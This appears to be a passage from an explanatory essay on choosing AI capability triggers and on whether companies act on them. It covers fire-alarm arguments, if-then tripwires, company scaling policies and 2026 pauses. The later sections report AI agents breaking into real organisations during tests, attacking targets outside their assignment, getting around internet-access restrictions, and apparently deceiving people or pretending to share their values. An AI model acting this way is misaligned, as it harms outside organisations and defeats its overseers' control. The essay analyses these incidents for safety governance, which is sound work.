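They are also hard to observe. No company will dismiss all its researchers to see what happens, and nobody would hand research over to AI systems that could barely do it, so AI could reach adequacy without anyone noticing. Forecasts can also depend heavily on the exact definition. Cotra says that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast. She had earlier defined full automation as the point at which the leading company would slow by less than 25% if it lost all its technical staff, a figure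 she called arbitrary.

Effects are therefore more useful for defining a danger than for warning of it. A group could start with an effect such as parity with human researchers in AI research, ask researchers which parts of their work AI still can't do, and map how those parts depend on one another. It could then set its trigger at an ability that comes early on the map and can be tested fairly.

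### A checklist for the five candidates

Four questions catch most of these failures before anyone commits to a threshold:

- Would people who disagree about AGI agree on whether a machine had reached it, and could they still measure it at that level?
- Would a narrow system, or one that had seen the answers, fail?
- Does AGI need this ability, or something that the ability depends on?
- Is the gap likely to be longer than the lead time?

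| Candidate | Clear? | Hard to pass narrowly? | On the path to AGI? | Early enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert-level translation | Only for named languages and kinds of text | No, a small specialised model passed | Partly, since general models learn it from predicting text | Unknown |
| Human-level vision | Only for named tasks | No for labelling photographs, more so for whole scenes | Doubtful, since general assistants came first | Perhaps not |
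| Proof-finding | Yes, once people agree on a formal statement | Partly, but cheap checking helps machines | Disputed | Probably not for building a field |
| Autonomous medical planning | Permission is clear, ability less so | Yes for a patient's whole care, no for a single decision | Partly | Doubtful, since permission can take years |
| Whole-brain emulation | Yes, if a copied animal has to remember its training | Yes | Only if emulation is the route | No for a human brain |

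Clearer wording would improve several answers in the first column, but it would often make answers in the second column worse. The more exactly someone specifies a task, the easier it is to build or train a system that can do that task and little else.

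## Whether people act when a milestone is passed

A trigger also works only if people act on it. A machine can reach a well-chosen threshold on time, and everyone can agree that it has, without anybody doing what they had planned.

### The smoke-filled room

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that there is no fire alarm for AGI. He started from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley reported in 1968, in which students filled out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors feigning indifference reported it only 10% of the time. The psychologists also tested eight groups of three ordinary students. In five of them nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Somebody reported it in the other three groups, or 38%, compared with the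 98% (1 − 0.25³) expected if each student had been as likely to report it as a student who was alone.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened over nothing. Each person tries to seem calm while watching the others, sees only calm faces, and decides there is no emergency. A fire alarm ends this by creating common knowledge, even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire. Everyone hears the alarm, knows that the others have heard it, and knows that nobody will laugh at them for leaving.

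So an event could be good evidence that AGI is near and still fail as an alarm. Yudkowsky expected that people could dispute every sign short of a working AGI, because anyone can say that the task was easier than it looked, as was true of chess. He also did not trust experts to see AGI coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. People who knew less about the work had even less warning.

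Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had just agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident no machine would do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers: a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas. Language models passed 90% on the schemas in 2019, at about the time the two years ended.

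He also doubted that people who ignore a distant danger would handle a nearer one well. In the early years of his institute, MIRI, donors who planned to give "next year" often postponed again when that year came. He advised anyone who intended to work on AGI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they could, and to publish it even if it was bad.

One reader of the essay compared the uncertainty to rolling a 20-sided die. Someone waiting for a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before rolling it, so a forecaster whose estimate never gets shorter may be reasoning correctly. But if AGI arrives this way, a trigger is useless, because no earlier event shows that the wait is nearly over.

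### Alarms as something people build

Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that even fire alarms seldom work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, a fire alarm also rang, but the people sitting with actors stayed in their seats. A fire at a Woolworths store in 1979 killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

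She thinks alarms help mostly in other ways. They wake people up, and they give a nervous person a reason to leave other than their own judgment. In a school or dormitory, the authorities require everyone to leave when the alarm sounds and will punish anyone who doesn't. People can also decide beforehand to go outside if the alarm sounds, so that nobody can mistake their leaving for panic.

Grace tentatively accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious in groups, though she is not sure the smoke experiment proves it. The students who stayed said they thought the smoke was something harmless, such as steam or smog, and two suggested it was a truth gas. In an earlier study, people reacted less when others were present, even if the others could not see their reactions.

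Grace disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about what happens before AGI arrives. He expects the signs to look about equally uncertain until very near the end, which leaves a choice between acting now and acting too late. She expects evidence and concern to build up gradually, so people can join in at many different points. When there might be a fire, for example, one person asks whether anyone else smells smoke, another goes to look, and the group slowly becomes worried or relaxes. Scientists' concerns about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA seem to have spread this way, without a single moment when everyone agreed. If someone has good reasons for not working on AGI yet, Grace says, the lack of an alarm shouldn't change their mind. One critic of her essay answered that people have rarely coordinated well ahead of a danger without some mechanism for doing so, and gave Covid-19 as the obvious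 counterexample.

Grace thinks people can build such a mechanism, as they did with fire alarms. Somebody designed a detector, chose how much smoke should set it off, and arranged for people to leave when it did. She also observes that writing a cautious rule for a future emergency doesn't make the author look scared, so embarrassment is less of an obstacle to writing the rule than to acting in the moment. This is one of the better arguments for choosing a trigger in advance.

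### Go, the spring of 2022 and ChatGPT

Before 2016, some people had named Go as a game that machines would master only shortly before AGI. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo used fairly general methods, which made it a more worrying sign than the chess computer Deep Blue, but he saw no way to tell whether it meant that AGI was ten years away. AI researchers did not become more alarmed in the years that followed. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for when machines would do every task better than people hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. AlphaGo did prompt some people to act, but by building more AI. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor, called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment" in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018).

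In early April 2022, after a week of striking papers from AI laboratories, a LessWrong user urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI safety, to sound the alarm. The user thought it more than 30% likely that extremely dangerous systems were three to seven years away. Within days the user withdrew the call but not the estimate of how near AGI was. One commenter complained that the post contained no plan, and another feared that a successful alarm would lead governments to pass hasty, badly designed rules. Most of these readers already took the danger seriously, so embarrassment can't have been the main obstacle to acting, but they didn't know what to do.

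ChatGPT's release in late 2022 came closest to being an alarm. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes a surge of interest in AI's benefits and risks after ChatGPT came out, followed in 2023 by several new efforts to test models for dangerous abilities. The median date in Grace and colleagues' survey shifted earlier by 13 years. But nobody had chosen ChatGPT as a trigger. It probably had this effect because anyone could try it. This fits Grace's account of how concern spreads, though the concern spread faster than her examples suggest.

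Yudkowsky said the agreement would never come, and it still hasn't. The title of an Associated Press report from September 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, shows the continuing disagreement.

### Writing the response down first

The LessWrong user of 2022 had a warning but no plan. In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, helped develop a proposal that combines the two. Carnegie's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains it. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, and to delay releasing or developing the model if the safeguards are not ready.

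In his main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to guide a malicious amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. He suggests the definition could require that the model give an amateur with a college education, $50,000 and six months more than a 10% chance of success. A developer with such a model could release it only if determined users reliably failed to get this help from it, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that couldn't meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

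In older proposals such as Etzioni's, an impressive achievement serves as a sign that something dangerous is coming. A tripwire is the dangerous ability itself, so nobody has to work out what it implies about when AGI will arrive. A model could translate novels perfectly without triggering one, while a much less impressive model might trigger one by being good at a single harmful task. People with very different AI timelines can therefore accept the same commitment. Those who expect the ability soon will expect to need safeguards soon, and those who think it is decades away will expect little more than routine testing.

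Etzioni wanted people to start designing off-switches when his canary milestones were passed, but a tripwire requires safeguards that already work when a model reaches it. Safety research therefore has to start early enough to finish by then. Karnofsky wanted companies to predict when their models would reach each tripwire and to hire enough people to be ready. He also suggested leaving a buffer by acting when tests show that a model is close.

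Not every harmful ability deserves a tripwire. Karnofsky looked for abilities that might appear fairly soon, that call for safeguards which are hard to prepare, and that carry a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. He expected fraud to fail the last test, because banks would improve their defences after the first incidents. His six candidates are:

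- helping an amateur to make and release a chemical or biological weapon;
- helping a state with moderate resources to make far more damaging weapons of this kind;
- making professional persuasion much cheaper for the effect it has;
- greatly improving such a state's cyber operations;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of serious software flaws;
- automating AI research or greatly speeding it up.

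Most tests of these abilities are much easier than the real task. A poor score is reassuring, because a model that can't answer basic questions about biology could hardly advise anyone on making a weapon. But a good score is only weak evidence that the model could do the real task. Karnofsky therefore wanted each tripwire to have a "limit eval", the hardest test anyone could realistically run. For the first tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless project as difficult as making a weapon. If a model passed, he thought the developer should assume it might well have the dangerous ability.

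By late 2024 three leading companies had published frameworks along these lines. Carnegie Endowment compares them as they stood that year:

| Company | Name for the thresholds | What the company promised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" | Not to release a model still rated High after safeguards, or to develop further one still rated Critical |
| Anthropic | AI Safety Levels (ASL) | To adopt stricter protections at each level, and to pause if they were not ready |
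| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | To choose protections case by case, and to pause or take extra precautions if they were not ready |

### What companies did at their thresholds

Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections into effect in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says its policy led it to build better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The company could do this alone and at a reasonable cost, so the episode is good evidence that a written threshold can get a company to take affordable precautions.

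On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original committed the company to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

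One of Anthropic's three reasons for the change is that the thresholds turned out to be much harder to judge than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty weakened its case.

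Anthropic also found governments slow to act and increasingly concerned with competitiveness. It doubted that any company could provide the strongest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic still publishes thresholds, including one for AI that could fit two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018–2024, into one year. At that point the company plans to carry out ambitious security research, log and analyse all its critical development work, and publish a risk report reviewed by at least one outside expert. It no longer promises to stop. It recommends that the industry do more, including making a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states could not use the model to cause a catastrophe.

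OpenAI reached a higher threshold later that year. In February it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would be Critical, the top rating, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was its first Critical model, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later.

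OpenAI did limit access, giving Astra's full cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A quick release can be consistent with a high threshold, because even the 2024 rules let OpenAI continue once safeguards had lowered the rating. But OpenAI itself decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

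*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Karnofsky's cyber tripwires concern what people could do with a model's help, so they are a poor guide to what a model might do unasked.

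### Pauses that followed incidents

Most of the pauses in the summer of 2026 came after something had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked a real company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

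In September 2026 an agent got around restrictions on internet access during an OpenAI training run. OpenAI then announced a broader pause that covered all other training of its most capable models and any testing or use of them with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

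No one had listed these incidents as capability milestones. They probably worked better as triggers than milestones do, because a break-in at a real organisation leaves less doubt than a benchmark score about what a model can do in the world. But somebody has already been harmed by the time the company reacts. With a more capable model, the first incident might be too serious to serve as a warning.

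The August pause in work on Astra is a partial exception, since it followed a judgment about a threshold. But OpenAI made that judgment 18 days after finding that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face, and it is hard to say whether OpenAI would have been as cautious without the attack.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people should have reacted much earlier. It lists warning signs that a commitment written in 2020 would have named, such as a model that appears to deceive people or pretends to share their values. Models have since done these things or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause. The argument is a useful check on how far expectations have drifted. However, the list was written after the events, when it was easy to pick signs that had already appeared. The post also admits that nobody knows which safeguards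 are appropriate, so its commitments name the triggers but leave the response mostly undefined.

### Whether a company can bind itself

Anthropic's change of policy raises the question of whether the original pledge was ever binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that it was easy to think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. But Odysseus couldn't untie himself and his crew had orders not to help, whereas Anthropic could change its commitments by publishing a new version.

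The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, four of them after version 3.0. The policy needs revision to stay current, but outsiders have to compare each version with the last to see whether the company has tightened or loosened its promises.

Anthropic's best argument for dropping the pledge is that a careful company can't keep the world safe by pausing while its rivals continue. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

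But every leading company can say the same. If they all do, none of them will pause, even if each would prefer that they all did. Anthropic has partly addressed this with commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. This is sensible, but it requires that the companies can check on one another.

Karnofsky predicted much of this in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, he thought voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities in the long run, and should mainly serve as trials for later regulation. He also suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals were close to overtaking them without following similar rules. Such a clause protects careful companies from losing to careless ones, but it also releases them from their promises when competition is fiercest, which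 may be when a pause matters most.

A published threshold can still have some influence on a company, because breaking a public promise hurts its reputation and staff morale. Suppose the company considers that harm as bad as losing three months of progress. It will then keep a promise to pause for two weeks, but not one to pause for a year. The events of 2026 roughly fit this pattern. Companies accepted several pauses of a few weeks, while Anthropic dropped a pledge that could have stopped it indefinitely.

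In Grace's dormitory, students leave when the alarm rings partly because someone else wrote the rule and will enforce it. AI companies face only a little outside rule-making and enforcement so far. California, New York and the European Union have built on the companies' frameworks, and Anthropic says these governments have begun to require developers to write and publish them. This requirement makes the subject harder to ignore, but a company that chooses its own thresholds can still choose lenient ones. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

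AI companies took some steps in this direction in September 2026. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. At the end of the month, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. NDTV Profit describes its terms in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*. Evaluators and auditors could make it harder for a company to pretend that a model is below a threshold, but under either promise the company could still move the threshold.
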